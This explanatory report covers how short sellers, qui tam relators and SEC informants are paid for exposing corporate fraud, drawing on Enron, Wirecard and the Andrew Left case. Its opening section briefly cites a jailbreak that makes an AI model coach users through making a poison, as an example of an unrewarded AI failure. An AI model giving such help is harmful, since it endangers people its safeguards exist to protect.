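# Financial rewards for exposing wrongdoing and their absence for AI failures

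## Who exposes wrongdoing and what it earns or costs them

People in the United States can make money by exposing corporate wrongdoing in three main ways. Short sellers sell borrowed shares in a company, hoping to buy them back at a lower price, so they profit when bad news about the company spreads. Private citizens can sue under the False Claims Act, a federal law against cheating the government, and keep a share of what the government recovers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the stock markets, pays informants part of the money it collects from wrongdoers.

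A trader who works out that a company's accounts are false may be able to earn two of these rewards at once. Institutional Investor's *Activist Short Sellers Are the SEC's Biggest Whistleblowers* describes research by Alexander Platt, a law professor at the University of Kansas, who found that the SEC had paid nearly $300 million to short sellers and other outsiders since its award programme began in 2010. That was in addition to anything the short sellers made on the shares. Someone who carefully documents that a widely used AI model will coach users through making a poison may have found something that matters more to the public than a misstated profit. But if no share price falls and no authority collects a penalty, none of the three rewards pays anything. The developer may offer a small payment for such reports, but otherwise the person earns nothing.

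An AI failure occurs when an AI system behaves harmfully, or contrary to what its developer intended or claimed, whether or not anyone broke a law. AI washing is making false or exaggerated claims to investors or customers about what a company's AI does. People can demonstrate an AI failure with a jailbreak, an input that makes a model produce what its safeguards should block. A bug bounty is a payment a company offers to outsiders who privately report faults in its products.

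A whistleblower is a person who reports wrongdoing to an authority, the press or the public, usually from inside the organisation. An activist short seller sells a company's shares short and publishes research against it. A qui tam suit is a lawsuit that a private person, the relator, brings on the government's behalf for a share of the money recovered. The sanction is the money that a court or agency orders a wrongdoer to pay, including penalties and surrendered profits. The award is the informant's payment, normally a percentage of the sanction collected. Whistleblower protection is a legal ban on retaliation against people who report wrongdoing, which gives them remedies but no reward.

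### Who found the frauds

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) provides a much-cited count of who exposes corporate fraud. Its October 2009 manuscript (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) sets out the method and the counts in full. The three finance professors began with 2,171 class actions that shareholders had brought under federal securities law between 1996 and 2004, and kept the 501 that involved US companies with at least $750 million in assets. They then excluded suits that judges had dismissed, suits that had settled for less than $3 million (the line earlier researchers had drawn between nuisance suits and serious ones) and several kinds of case in which the company's management was not the culprit. Last, they removed 14 companies that seemed to have settled only to avoid bad publicity.

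That left 216 cases, including Enron, WorldCom and HealthSouth. Strictly speaking, these are alleged frauds, because the companies settled before any verdict and almost never admitted wrongdoing.

For each case, the researchers read about 800 news articles to identify who had set off the exposure of the fraud. This was not always the person the press made famous. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, not Sherron Watkins, the insider whom the media called the Enron whistleblower. To check their choices, they looked at share prices over the two days around the date when they judged the fraud had come out. Prices fell by 20% on average, after adjusting for market movements.

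The company's management or board revealed the problem in 64 of the 216 cases. The percentages below are shares of the other 152 cases (142 in the first coding), in which someone else revealed it. The last column gives more weight to cases with larger settlements and fines.

| Who exposed the fraud | First coding | After adjusting for short selling | Weighted by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 (18.3%) | 26 (17.1%) | 16.8% |
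| Short sellers | 5 (3.5%) | 22 (14.5%) | 13.9% |
| Analysts | 24 (16.9%) | 21 (13.8%) | 15.9% |
| Media | 22 (15.5%) | 20 (13.2%) | 23.5% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 20 (14.1%) | 20 (13.2%) | 9.3% |
| Auditors | 16 (11.3%) | 16 (10.5%) | 7.4% |
| SEC | 10 (7.0%) | 10 (6.6%) | 5.7% |
| Clients or competitors | 9 (6.3%) | 7 (4.6%) | 1.8% |
| Shareholders | 5 (3.5%) | 5 (3.3%) | 3.5% |
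| Law firms | 5 (3.5%) | 5 (3.3%) | 2.3% |

Auditors and the SEC, the two groups with a legal duty to look for wrongdoing, together expose about one in six cases. Employees expose about the same share, though most have no such duty.

The number of cases in the row for short sellers more than quadruples between the first coding and the second. Short sellers have good reason to hide their part in a revelation, because companies may cut them off from information or sue them. Dyck and colleagues therefore looked at short interest, the number of shares that traders have sold short and not yet bought back. If average short interest over the three months before the revelation was more than three standard deviations above the level of the year before, they credited the case to short sellers instead. This moved 17 cases, of which ten had been credited to the company's own disclosure, three to analysts,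 two to the media and two to clients or competitors.

The researchers think the adjusted figure is more credible, though they also call the method generous. It relies on trading, and trading ahead of a revelation does not prove that the trader caused it. Karpoff and Lou (2010), in *Short Sellers and Financial Misconduct*, found that unusual short interest climbs steadily over the 19 months before a company's false accounts become public, so plenty of short sellers see a fraud coming and wait. Such a slow build-up would also raise the baseline in the three-standard-deviation test and hide some short sellers from it, so the error could run in either direction. In the 112 cases where Dyck and colleagues trusted their coding most, short sellers account for 9.8%. The adjusted figure of 14.5% is probably too high, and the first figure of 3.5% is surely too low, since a short seller who tips off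 a reporter leaves little trace.

Secondary accounts have added to the confusion. The Whistleblowers Blog's *University of Chicago Researcher Finds Whistleblowers Are Best Detectors of Fraud* (2010) presents short sellers' 14.5% as a share of all 216 cases. On that base, short sellers detected about 10% and employees 12%. Other figures come from the 2007 working paper, in which Dyck and colleagues gave employees 19%, industry regulators 16% and auditors 14%, but the later version supersedes these.

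### What exposure earned or cost

Dyck and colleagues then asked why some people expose frauds and others who could have do not. They treated each case as a choice among the ten possible detectors in the table and estimated how each detector's situation affected the chance that it exposed the fraud. Detectors with a direct monetary incentive, meaning short sellers and health care employees, were 23 percentage points more likely to expose the fraud. Career incentives raised the likelihood by 11.5 points. Lack of inside access lowered it by 15 points, although this effect faded once the larger cases got more weight.

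They also followed individual careers, but this sample is biased because it includes only people who chose to speak. Those who considered speaking and kept quiet presumably expected worse outcomes. The results below therefore likely overstate what a typical insider could hope to gain and understate what he or she would risk.

Of the 16 auditors who exposed a client's fraud, half lost that client within the year, compared with about 15% of auditors at companies where another outsider exposed the fraud and 5% at large companies in general. There was no clear sign that they won new business to make up for it. Stock analysts who exposed fraud neither gained nor lost much overall. They were already eminent (half held a place in the main industry ranking, compared with a tenth of their peers) and were not promoted more often afterwards, though they may have had fewer demotions.

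Journalists who exposed fraud had better career outcomes than their peers. Of the 17 whose careers the researchers could trace, 18% had moved to a better job within a year and none to a worse one. Among 154 colleagues in similar posts, 10% moved to a better job and 12% to a worse one. But journalists pursue big stories. A September 2009 draft by Dyck and colleagues put the median total of settlements and fines at $145.5 million for frauds that the media exposed and $34 million for all 152 cases.

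Employees fared worst. The whistleblower stayed unnamed in 10 of the 27 employee cases. Of those named, 82% lost their jobs, quit under duress or had their responsibilities cut sharply. George Galatis, an engineer at Northeast Utilities, appeared on the cover of *Time* magazine and reached a settlement with the company, but said he would not do it again. Weston Smith, a vice president at HealthSouth who had been involved in the fraud, was sentenced to 27 months. Dyck and colleagues write in their summary of the article that employees "seem to lose outright", except those who can bring a qui tam suit.

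In the exceptional cases, the reward can be very large. Three settled qui tam cases in the sample paid $35 million, $35 million and $70 million, which gives the average of $46.7 million that the researchers report. That average is questionable because their table lists the same man, Donald McLendon, for both $35 million entries. It therefore covers at most two people and may count one award twice. The $70 million case was Jim Alderson's. He lost his job at the hospital company Quorum and moved through five towns in the next ten years. Mark Parker, a branch manager at Apria Healthcare, also filed a qui tam suit, but the government declined to join it, and the researchers record no payment.

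To test whether the prospect of such money brings people forward, Dyck and colleagues compared health care with other industries. Qui tam suits work only where someone has defrauded the government, and health care companies draw much of their revenue from government programmes. Employees exposed 7 of the 17 health care frauds (41%) and 19 of the 135 frauds in other industries (14%). A gap that wide would arise by chance about once in 200 times. The gap remained when the researchers allowed for the possibilities that employees in regulated industries are more sensitive to wrongdoing and that flatter hierarchies let more of them see it.

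This is the article's best evidence that rewards matter, but it rests on only seven cases, and not all of them involved a reward. The list of employee cases includes seven health care companies, Apria, Columbia/HCA, Olsten, Quorum, HealthSouth, PhyCor and Tenet, and the researchers record a qui tam suit at only the first four. Someone at the other three might have come forward hoping for an award and never sued, but nothing in the data shows this.

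The usual objection to rewards is that they attract false accusations. Dyck and colleagues looked for this by comparing how many of the original shareholder suits failed their filters. In health care 13 of 30 failed, compared with 272 of 471 (58%) elsewhere. They print the health care figure as 36.7%, but 13 of 30 is 43%, which narrows the gap. Health care still does no worse. However, these are shareholders' suits, filed by lawyers after a price drop. A relator with a bad case would file a different kind of suit, which the sample does not contain, so the comparison is only mildly reassuring about rewards.

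Protection without reward had less visible effect. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, strengthened the ban on firing employees who report fraud. Employees exposed 21 of the 114 externally detected frauds that ended before the Act (18%) and 5 of the 38 that ended afterwards (13%). This fall doesn't show that protection deters people, because auditors became far more active in the same period and their share rose from 6% to 24%, leaving a smaller share for other groups. Five cases are too few to support a firm conclusion, except that there was no surge in exposures by protected employees. The researchers suggest this is because a law can protect someone's current job without protecting their next promotion or their colleagues' goodwill, and it can't protect even the job if the company goes bankrupt.

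### The informant's calculation

An informant who stands to receive a share of a sanction can put the decision in one line:

expected gain = p × s × F − C

Here p is the chance that the case succeeds and the wrongdoer pays, s is the informant's share, F is the sanction, and C is the informant's personal cost, made up of lost earnings, legal fees, strain, and the work of finding the evidence. Many employees do little or no work to find evidence because they come across the wrongdoing in their jobs, but for a short seller working from public filings, that work can make up most of C.

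If the chance of success (p) is 5%, the informant's share (s) is 20% and the sanction (F) is $50 million, success would pay $10 million, and the expected reward is $500,000 before subtracting the informant's costs (C). An employee who earns $200,000 a year and then cannot find work for three years loses $600,000, which leaves an expected loss of $100,000. At the same odds and share, the sanction would have to be $60 million for that employee to break even. The median total of settlements and fines in the sample of Dyck and colleagues was $34 million, and much of that was compensation to shareholders, of which informants receive no share.

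Delay and risk make the real calculation worse than the formula. The qui tam awards in the sample took between five and ten years to arrive, while C falls due at once. At an interest rate of 5%, a promise of $500,000 in ten years is worth about $307,000 now. The $500,000 is also an average over many attempts. A law firm or an investment fund can spread the risk over many cases, but an employee usually gets one attempt, and nineteen times in twenty he or she bears all of C and receives nothing.

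A short seller's gain is the size of the position multiplied by the percentage fall in the share price, less the cost of borrowing the shares. It does not depend on F. With the average fall of 20% that Dyck and colleagues measured, a $10 million position makes $2 million within days, before borrowing costs, whether or not a court ever rules.

### Four conditions for a reward

Both calculations depend on four conditions that any reward for exposing wrongdoing must meet: a source of money, an event that triggers payment, a claimant with evidence that others can check, and a law or contract that entitles that claimant to collect. In a short sale, the money comes from the traders on the other side, and the trigger is the fall in price. Investors can check the published research against the company's filings, and anyone who can borrow the shares and is not trading on inside information may collect.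 In a qui tam suit, the defendant's money passes through the government, and the trigger is a recovery. The government and the court examine the evidence, and a statute entitles the relator to payment.

The conditions correspond loosely to the terms of the formula. F is zero if there is no source of money or no triggering event, p approaches zero if nobody else can check the evidence, and s is zero if the claimant has no entitlement. Because these three terms are multiplied, one missing condition can leave the informant with only C. AI failures can fall short at an early condition, the triggering event, because a model may behave dangerously without causing a loss, breaking a law or moving a share price.

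A person who fails only the last condition fares no better. Ted Beatty, a management trainee at the energy company Dynegy, had information that helped expose a fraud there. Dyck and colleagues, drawing on the *Wall Street Journal*, describe how he tried to earn money from it. He began to sell Dynegy's shares short but stopped when he realised he was breaking insider trading rules. He gave his information to a short seller, who did not pay him. A newspaper refused to buy it, the government would not hire him as a consultant, and a lawyer for shareholders gave him one small consulting contract. By then he had lost his job and could not find another. He received threats, somebody broke into his home, and he left his home town.

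## How short sellers profited from exposing Enron and Wirecard

Ted Beatty had to give up his short sale because he had learned about Dynegy from the inside. Outsiders who become suspicious of a company from its published accounts are allowed to trade on that suspicion. Several did so with Enron and Wirecard before the two companies collapsed.

### How a short sale works

Short sellers borrow shares, usually through a broker, from a pension fund or another long-term owner that lends them for a fee. They immediately sell the shares at the market price. During the loan, they pay the lending fee and reimburse the owner for any missed dividends. Later they buy the same number of shares and return them to the lender.

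A short seller who borrows 10,000 shares and sells them at €100 each takes in €1 million. If the price then falls to €2, the seller can buy them back for €20,000 and make €980,000 before fees. If the price rises to €190, buying them back costs €1.9 million, a loss of €900,000.

This short seller can make at most €1 million, because a share price cannot fall below zero, but there is no limit on the loss. An ordinary buyer of the same shares can lose at most €1 million, with no limit on the gain.

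Waiting is also expensive, so a short seller can be right about a company and still run out of money before other investors agree. A lending fee of 5% a year on €1 million is €50,000, and the fee can be several times as much for shares that many people want to short. The broker keeps the proceeds of the sale as security and demands more cash whenever the price rises. If the price reaches €190, the short seller must have provided at least another €900,000, or the broker will close the trade at a loss. The lender can usually ask for the shares back too, sometimes at a bad time for the short seller.

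These prices are close to Wirecard's. Its shares peaked at just over €190 in September 2018, traded at about €100 in mid-June 2020 and fell below €2 later that month.

Activist short sellers publish their research partly to make the share price fall sooner. If they persuade other investors to sell, they can take their profit earlier and pay less in fees for borrowing the shares. This makes exposing wrongdoing profitable, but critics object that a persuasive falsehood can push the price down too.

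### Enron

Enron, a Houston company that traded gas and electricity, reported revenue of about $100 billion for 2000 and filed for bankruptcy on 2 December 2001. Jim Chanos, founder of the New York investment firm Kynikos Associates, had been selling its shares short for a year. He explained why at a House Committee on Energy and Commerce hearing on 6 February 2002, published as *Lessons Learned from Enron's Collapse* (2002).

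The short seller Jim Chanos became interested in Enron in October 2000, when a friend asked whether he had seen an article by Jonathan Weil in the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, according to *Anyone Could Have Seen Enron Coming* (2013), a blog's reprint of his account. Weil had written about "gain-on-sale" accounting at energy traders, including Enron. Under this method, a company that signs a long contract estimates all the profit the contract will ever bring and immediately reports what that profit is worth today.

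This worried Chanos because the reported profit depended on managers' estimates. If a company expects a ten-year contract to earn $1 million a year, those payments are worth about $6.7 million today at an interest rate of 8%. The company can report all of that in the first year, when it has received only $1 million in cash. If the managers assume $1.5 million a year instead, the reported profit rises to about $10.1 million, and outsiders can't easily tell which assumption is reasonable. When an estimate proves too high, the company has to write off the difference. It can hide the write-off by signing bigger contracts on equally optimistic assumptions, but then it needs even bigger ones the next year.

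According to Chanos's prepared remarks from 2002, his firm, Kynikos, then read Enron's 1999 annual report, the Form 10-K that every listed US company files with the SEC. Even with the flattering accounting, Enron was earning only about 7% before tax on the capital it used, and Chanos put the cost of that capital nearer 9%. On those figures, Enron was losing about $2 a year on every $100 it employed while reporting a profit. Kynikos began selling the shares short in November 2000.

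Other details in the filings made Chanos more suspicious. Footnotes described deals between Enron and separate entities run by one of its own executives, and Chanos and his colleagues could not work out what the deals did to Enron's finances, even after repeated readings. Senior executives were selling their own shares. Enron was also telling analysts that its new business of trading space on fibre-optic networks could be worth $20 to $30 a share. Kynikos was already betting against telecoms companies at the time because the industry had built far too much capacity. When the chief executive, Jeffrey Skilling, resigned without warning in August 2001, Chanos increased his bet against Enron.

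At first, he argued only that Enron's shares were far overpriced for a business that earned so little. The footnotes made him uneasy, but he could not turn that unease into an accusation of fraud. A short seller does not need to show fraud, because the trade makes money if the price falls, whether the cause is crime, incompetence or a bad market.

Chanos also discussed Enron with Wall Street analysts, several of whom admitted they could not explain how it made its money. He suggested to Bethany McLean, a reporter at *Fortune*, that she read the 10-K. In her article *Is Enron Overpriced?*, published in March 2001, she asked the company how it made its money but did not allege fraud. Chanos was not the first to suspect Enron. His suspicion came from Weil's article, which Malcolm Gladwell's *Open Secrets* (2007), in the *New Yorker*, traces to a tip from someone Weil knew in the money-management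 business.

Only the investors in this chain had a direct financial stake in the outcome. Enron's shares traded between $65 and $85 for most of November 2000 and were worth less than a dollar a year later. Kynikos's clients made $69, before fees, on each share the firm sold short at $70 and bought back at $1. Weil and McLean received their salaries and, in time, a good deal of professional credit.

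Sherron Watkins, a vice president at Enron, earned nothing for what she reported. In August 2001 she wrote to the chairman, Kenneth Lay, warning that the company might collapse in accounting scandals. The letter stayed inside Enron until congressional investigators released it the following January, after the bankruptcy. She testified on 14 February 2002, at a hearing recorded in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *The Financial Collapse of Enron* (2002). The SEC's general award programme did not exist until 2010. Even if it had existed in 2001, her letter alone would not have qualified for an award, because the programme pays for tips to the government and she had written to the company.

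One informant probably did receive an award. In March 2011, US newspapers reported that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had paid about $1.1 million to an anonymous person who had told it about Enron's tax schemes. The newspapers relied on the informant's lawyer, and the IRS, which keeps such payments confidential, has not confirmed the award. If the lawyer was right, the payment came almost ten years after Enron's bankruptcy and was for information about unpaid tax rather than the false accounts that made Enron notorious.

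### Wirecard

Wirecard, a card payment processor near Munich, was for a time Germany's most admired technology company. It joined the DAX, the index of Germany's largest listed companies, in September 2018. By then, doubts about its accounts had been in print for more than three years.

As with Enron, an investor alerted a reporter to Wirecard. Dan McCrum of the *Financial Times* recounts in his book *Money Men* (2022) that John Hempton, an Australian fund manager and short seller, told him about the company in 2014. In April 2015, McCrum began a series called *House of Wirecard* on the newspaper's finance blog. He pointed out inconsistencies in the company's figures and questioned what it had really bought when it took over a string of small Asian payment firms. Wirecard denied any irregularity and hired lawyers. The research firm J Capital reported the same year that the Asian operations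 it had visited looked much smaller than Wirecard claimed.

In February 2016 the previously unknown Zatarra Research published an anonymous report that accused Wirecard of laundering money and disguising payments for online gambling. Wirecard's shares fell by as much as a quarter and later recovered. Matthew Earl and Fraser Perring, who wrote the report, had sold the shares short. The German financial regulator, BaFin, then investigated whether the report was market manipulation. Munich prosecutors pursued Perring for years and eventually closed the case without a conviction.

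The Zatarra report is an awkward case for both admirers and critics of short sellers. It appeared anonymously, and its main accusations were not the ones that later brought Wirecard down, but it was right that something was badly wrong. Shorting Wirecard that early was also a poor investment. The shares cost around €40 at the start of 2016, and someone who sold 10,000 of them short at that price and held the position until the 2018 peak would have lost about €1.5 million on a sale that had brought in €400,000.

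#### The insider's documents

The evidence that changed the argument came from an employee, Pav Gill, who joined Wirecard's Singapore office as a lawyer in 2017. The next year, a colleague told him that finance staff were forging contracts and moving money in circles to fake sales. Gill started an internal investigation and brought in an outside law firm, which found signs of serious offences. Headquarters then took over the matter, and nothing happened. Gill has said the company forced him out that September. He had kept a large archive of emails and documents, and his mother began writing to journalists about it.

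On 30 January 2019 McCrum and his colleague Stefania Palma reported that a senior Wirecard finance executive was suspected of using forged contracts. Within two weeks the shares had lost more than a third of their value.

BaFin treated the fall in Wirecard's share price as a possible attack on the company. On 18 February 2019 it banned investors from opening or enlarging short positions in Wirecard for two months, the first time it had protected a single company in this way. It argued that the pressure on the shares threatened confidence in the whole German market. In April it filed a criminal complaint for suspected market manipulation against about a dozen people, including McCrum and Palma. Wirecard accused the *Financial Times* of colluding with short sellers, and the newspaper hired an outside law firm, which found no evidence of collusion. Prosecutors dropped their investigation of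 the two journalists in September 2020, after Wirecard had collapsed.

Short sellers could keep their existing positions under the ban. Many investors took the ban as a sign that the authorities believed Wirecard, although it contained no endorsement of the company's accounts. In the week after the ban ended, Wirecard announced a €900 million investment arranged by the Japanese group SoftBank.

#### The missing €1.9 billion

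In October 2019 the *Financial Times* published internal documents suggesting that much of Wirecard's profit came from customers who did not exist. This business ran through "third-party partners", companies that supposedly handled card payments for Wirecard in countries where it had no licence. Under pressure from investors, Wirecard asked the accounting firm KPMG for a special audit, which it evidently expected to settle the matter.

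KPMG reported in April 2020 that it could not establish whether Wirecard's third-party revenue for 2016 to 2018 was real. It also could not verify about €1 billion that Wirecard said trustees held for the company. On 18 June, Wirecard's regular auditor, EY, refused to approve the 2019 accounts because it could find no proof of €1.9 billion that Wirecard claimed to hold in two Philippine banks. Both banks said that the documents for these deposits were false and that Wirecard was not their client. Wirecard admitted on 22 June that the money probably did not exist and filed for insolvency three days later.

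Investors who were short Wirecard in June 2020, including Chanos, quickly made more than $1 billion combined, according to press estimates. Gill, who had supplied the most damaging documents, received none of this money, and there is no public record of any award to him. Like Beatty, he could not lawfully have sold the shares short.

#### What the supervisors missed

In November 2020, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the national regulators in the European Union, published a *Fast Track Peer Review* of Germany's supervision of Wirecard. Germany then had two bodies for checking company accounts. The private Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel looked first, and BaFin could step in if the company refused to cooperate or if BaFin doubted the panel's work. ESMA's reviewers found that each body had misunderstood what the other could do about suspected fraud,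 and that the panel had not dealt adequately with the allegations in the press. BaFin had reported to the finance ministry so often and in such detail, sometimes before it acted, that the reviewers saw a heightened risk of political influence. They also criticised BaFin's weak controls over its employees' shareholdings.

ESMA's review covered the checking of accounts and did not examine the short-selling ban. ESMA would have struggled to judge the ban impartially, since it had issued a favourable opinion on it the day it took effect. The falling share price could be explained by fraud at Wirecard or by a conspiracy against it, and the authorities put far more effort into investigating the conspiracy. They had some reason to suspect the short sellers, because traders had profited from each article and BaFin could see their positions. But short sellers would have profited from the fall under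 either explanation, so BaFin could not use those profits to determine which was right.

#### The trial

More than six years after Wirecard's collapse, the criminal case against its former chief executive, Markus Braun, is still undecided. Braun has been in custody since July 2020, and his trial, with two co-defendants, opened in Munich in December 2022. Prosecutors say that he and his accomplices invented billions in revenue, mainly through partner companies in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines. Braun says that he is innocent, that the business was real, and that a group around Jan Marsalek, the former board member who fled in 2020, stole the proceeds without his knowledge. In September 2024 a civil court in Munich ordered Braun and other former board members to pay €140 million in damages to the company's insolvency administrator.

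dpa-AFX's *Wirecard-Prozess* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the presiding judge, Markus Födisch, called Braun's defence speculation. He said the court had found no sign of the third-party business or of the theft. He also warned the defendants that, if convicted, they could have their earnings from the period of the alleged crimes confiscated. That would be just under €39 million for Braun and a little over €6 million for Oliver Bellenhaus, who has confessed and is the main prosecution witness. Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026) says the verdict is due on 14 January 2027. Some 50,000 shareholders will probably recover nothing, according to the Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess in München* (2026).

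### Whether short sellers detect misconduct early

The Enron and Wirecard cases cannot show how often short sellers are right, because people forget the honest companies that short sellers attacked. In the best-known systematic study, Karpoff and Lou examined more than 400 US companies that the SEC had disciplined for misrepresenting their finances between 1988 and 2005. For each company, they estimated the normal amount of short selling given its size, recent share performance and other traits, and subtracted that from the actual amount. The difference, called unusual short interest, grew over the 19 months before the misconduct was exposed.

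They also found that the build-up was larger where the misconduct was more serious, which is hard to explain if short sellers were merely reacting to general signs of trouble. Misconduct came to light sooner after it began in cases where short selling was further above its usual level. Short selling also limited how much the false accounts inflated the share price, so anyone who bought shares before the misconduct was exposed overpaid by less.

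The finding that short selling speeds discovery is the most open to doubt. Short sellers who pay monthly fees have a strong incentive to choose frauds that are about to be exposed. If they choose well, heavy short selling will precede early discovery even when it does nothing to cause it. Karpoff and Lou adjusted for features of the companies and the misconduct, but they could not assign short sellers to companies at random.

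Older rules restricted short selling while a share's price was falling. In an experiment from 2005 to 2007, the SEC lifted these restrictions for about a third of the companies in the Russell 3000, an index of large and medium-sized US companies, and picked them without regard to their conduct. Fang, Huang and Karpoff (2016), in *Short Selling and Earnings Management*, compared these companies with the rest. Managers at the selected companies manipulated their reported profits less during the experiment, but returned to their earlier practices when it ended. Frauds that had begun before the experiment were also more likely to be discovered at these companies.

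In principle, this is much better evidence of cause and effect. But dozens of research teams have used the same experiment to look for many different effects, and with so many attempts, some will find one by luck. Heath, Ringgenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Reusing Natural Experiments*, applied stricter tests to allow for this, and many of the published results no longer passed. I therefore put more weight on the narrower finding that short sellers anticipate misconduct than on the claim that they prevent it.

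Neither design measures how often a heavily shorted company turns out to be honest. Karpoff and Lou started with known offenders and looked backwards. Most targets could be honest even if short sellers are good at picking cheats. In an invented example, 30 of 1,000 companies are cheating, and short sellers bet heavily against half of those 30 and a tenth of the rest. Their targets are 15 dishonest companies and 97 honest ones. Any given cheat is five times as likely to be targeted as any given honest company, yet about 87% of the targets have done nothing wrong. Many of the 97 may be overpriced, which is a good reason to sell short but not grounds for an accusation.

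### The charge that they spread false reports

Companies targeted by short sellers usually accuse them of lying to make money. In the scheme they describe, called "short and distort", a short seller shorts the shares, publishes something alarming, and buys the shares back in the panic before the price recovers. The short seller can profit this way even if the company has committed no fraud.

There is good evidence that some people publish misleading articles to profit from a fall in a company's share price. Mitts (2020), in *Short and Distort*, studied 1,720 negative articles published under false names about medium-sized and large companies between 2010 and 2017. Share prices tended to fall after these articles and then rebound sharply, as one would expect if the articles had misled investors. Mitts estimated the total mispricing at more than $20 billion, and he found unusual trading in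 options (contracts that can pay off when a share price falls) around the articles. By comparing writing styles, he also found signs that some authors took a new name once readers had stopped trusting the old one.

A short seller can't use that last trick if he publishes under his own name or that of a firm he wants to keep running. If his reports keep proving wrong, investors stop reacting to them and his method stops working. His reputation is a check on him, but it only works over many reports and does little to protect the shareholders of the first few companies he targets.

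Companies' complaints are a poor guide to which short sellers are lying. *Go Down Fighting* (Lamont, 2012) collected cases in which US companies had fought short sellers with lawsuits, threats, calls for investigations or technical manoeuvres to make their shares harder to borrow. Over the following year, these companies' shares did worse than comparable ones by about 2% a month, which compounds to more than a fifth of their value. On average, the short sellers had been right that the shares were too expensive. Wirecard fits this pattern, but some of the companies that fought back will have had a just complaint.

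A regulator that punishes false reports may also have trouble telling which reports are false. Andrew Left, an American who publishes as Citron Research, claimed in 2012 that the Chinese property developer Evergrande was insolvent and had deceived investors. In 2016, a Hong Kong tribunal found that he had recklessly or negligently spread false or misleading information, and it barred him from the city's markets for five years. Evergrande defaulted in 2021, and Chinese regulators later found that it had enormously inflated its revenue in 2019 and 2020. Those findings don't prove that Left was right in 2012, but they make the tribunal's decision more open to question.

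### The prosecution of Andrew Left

Left is the defendant in the most important US case on activist short selling. He was previously best known for accusing the drug company Valeant of accounting irregularities in 2015, an accusation that was later confirmed. The US Justice Department's *First Superseding Indictment* (2026) describes him as an analyst, a trader and a frequent guest on business television. On 1 June 2026, a Los Angeles jury convicted him of taking part in a securities fraud scheme and of 12 further counts of securities fraud, and acquitted him on four counts.

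Prosecutors argued that Andrew Left deceived his followers about his own trades by taking a position, announcing it with a dramatic target price, and then closing it within hours or days, far from the target, without telling them. *Criminal Conviction of Activist Short Seller Andrew Left Signals New Era* (2026), an analysis by the US law firm Fenwick, stresses that the government's case did not depend on his research being false, and that regulators later pursued some of the companies he had criticised.

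The Straits Times' *Famed short-seller Andrew Left found guilty of securities fraud* gives an example from the trial. According to the government, Left shorted shares in Roku, which makes TV streaming devices, early on 8 January 2019. At 9.41 that morning he posted that the company was "uninvestible", and the price fell. He then wrote that he was watching Roku "from the side", as if he had no position. Prosecutors said he made $700,000 on the trade that day.

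Andrew Left's private messages also hurt him. After a quick profit on the cannabis company Cronos, he wrote that making money from the small investors who followed him was like taking "candy from a baby" (The Irish Times, *Short seller Andrew Left found guilty of securities fraud*, 2026). Prosecutors also said that he warned hedge funds about coming reports in return for part of their profits and arranged false invoices to hide the payments. When the US Justice Department charged him in July 2024, it put his profits from the scheme at $16 million or more (*United States v. Andrew Left*). After the verdict, it put them at more than $21 million (*Activist Short Seller Convicted for $21M Stock Market Manipulation Scheme*).

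Left took the unusual step of testifying, and said that he had believed what he wrote and knew of no law requiring him to hold a position for any length of time after publishing. The Standard's *US jury finds investor Andrew Left guilty of securities fraud* quotes his reaction to the verdict: "Not once did anyone say I lied". Before the trial, he had argued that fraud means depriving people of property, and that not disclosing his trades deprived nobody of any. He also said that having to disclose them would discourage people from publishing true information about companies.

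A rule that made short sellers hold a position until the price reached their target would have forced Wirecard's early critics to sit through years of losses, and few people would publish on those terms. But followers trust a short seller who states his position because they assume that somebody with his own money at stake must believe what he writes. If he says he is betting on a long fall while already buying the shares back, he gains that trust without taking the risk it is based on. He can avoid this problem by saying that he may close the trade immediately.

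Other activist short sellers drew the same lesson and began changing their legal notices after Left's indictment in 2024, according to Institutional Investor's *After Andrew Left's Conviction, Short Sellers Rewrite the Fine Print*. Muddy Waters, Carson Block's firm, used to state that it intended to begin buying back "a substantial majority" of its short position on publication. It has since added "possibly all", which Block calls the "Left Disclosure". If such a notice is enough to keep a short seller out of court, the verdict need not deter much honest research. Short sellers who also sell their ideas to hedge funds in advance have less reason to feel reassured, because the notice doesn't cover secret payments.

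The conviction may not stand. Bloomberg Law's *Short Seller Left Seeks Mistrial Over ‘Unusual’ Courtroom Error* (2026) reports that jurors had filled in an outdated verdict form and found Left guilty of lying to a federal agent, a charge that was not part of the trial. His lawyers later raised a more substantial objection concerning Daniel Bachus, the finance chief of Grand Canyon Education, who had testified that Left made false statements about the company. In August 2026 the company disclosed that authorities were investigating trades in its shares by someone who did not work there, and it put Bachus on leave. Nobody has publicly accused him of wrongdoing. Left's lawyers say Bachus was the only prosecution witness to link Left to false statements rather than omissions, and that the jury should have known about the investigation.

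Law Street Media's *When Wall Street's Watchdogs Become the Suspects* reports that the court has scheduled argument on the new-trial motion for 1 December 2026 and Left's sentencing, originally set for 31 August, for 8 December. Left faces up to 25 years in prison on the scheme count alone.

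## How the False Claims Act pays people who sue for the government

Unlike a short seller, a relator (the person who sues for the government under the False Claims Act) isn't paid until the government recovers money. But the relator risks no money on a share price, can sue a company that has no listed shares, and knows from the start roughly what percentage of the recovery the law awards.

Congress passed the Act in 1863 because suppliers were cheating the Union Army, as Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos recount in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (2021). Anyone who knowingly submitted a false claim owed the government twice its loss, plus $2,000 per claim. A private person who sues for the government under the Act is called a relator, and the suit is called "qui tam", short for a Latin phrase about a person who sues for the king as well as for himself. Congress cut back relators'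 rewards and their right to sue in 1943, and the law fell largely out of use. Congress revived it in 1986, after abuses by defence contractors, raising the damages from double to triple, setting the penalty at $5,000 to $10,000 per false claim, and giving relators more money and a larger part in the case.

### The sealed complaint and the government's decision

In a hypothetical case, a nurse discovers that her hospital bills Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, for treatments it never gave. She hires a lawyer, who files a complaint in a federal court and serves it only on the government. The court keeps the complaint sealed for at least 60 days, so the hospital does not know that she has sued. If she discusses the case in public during that time, the court can dismiss it and she may lose any reward, whereas an activist short seller makes money by publishing.

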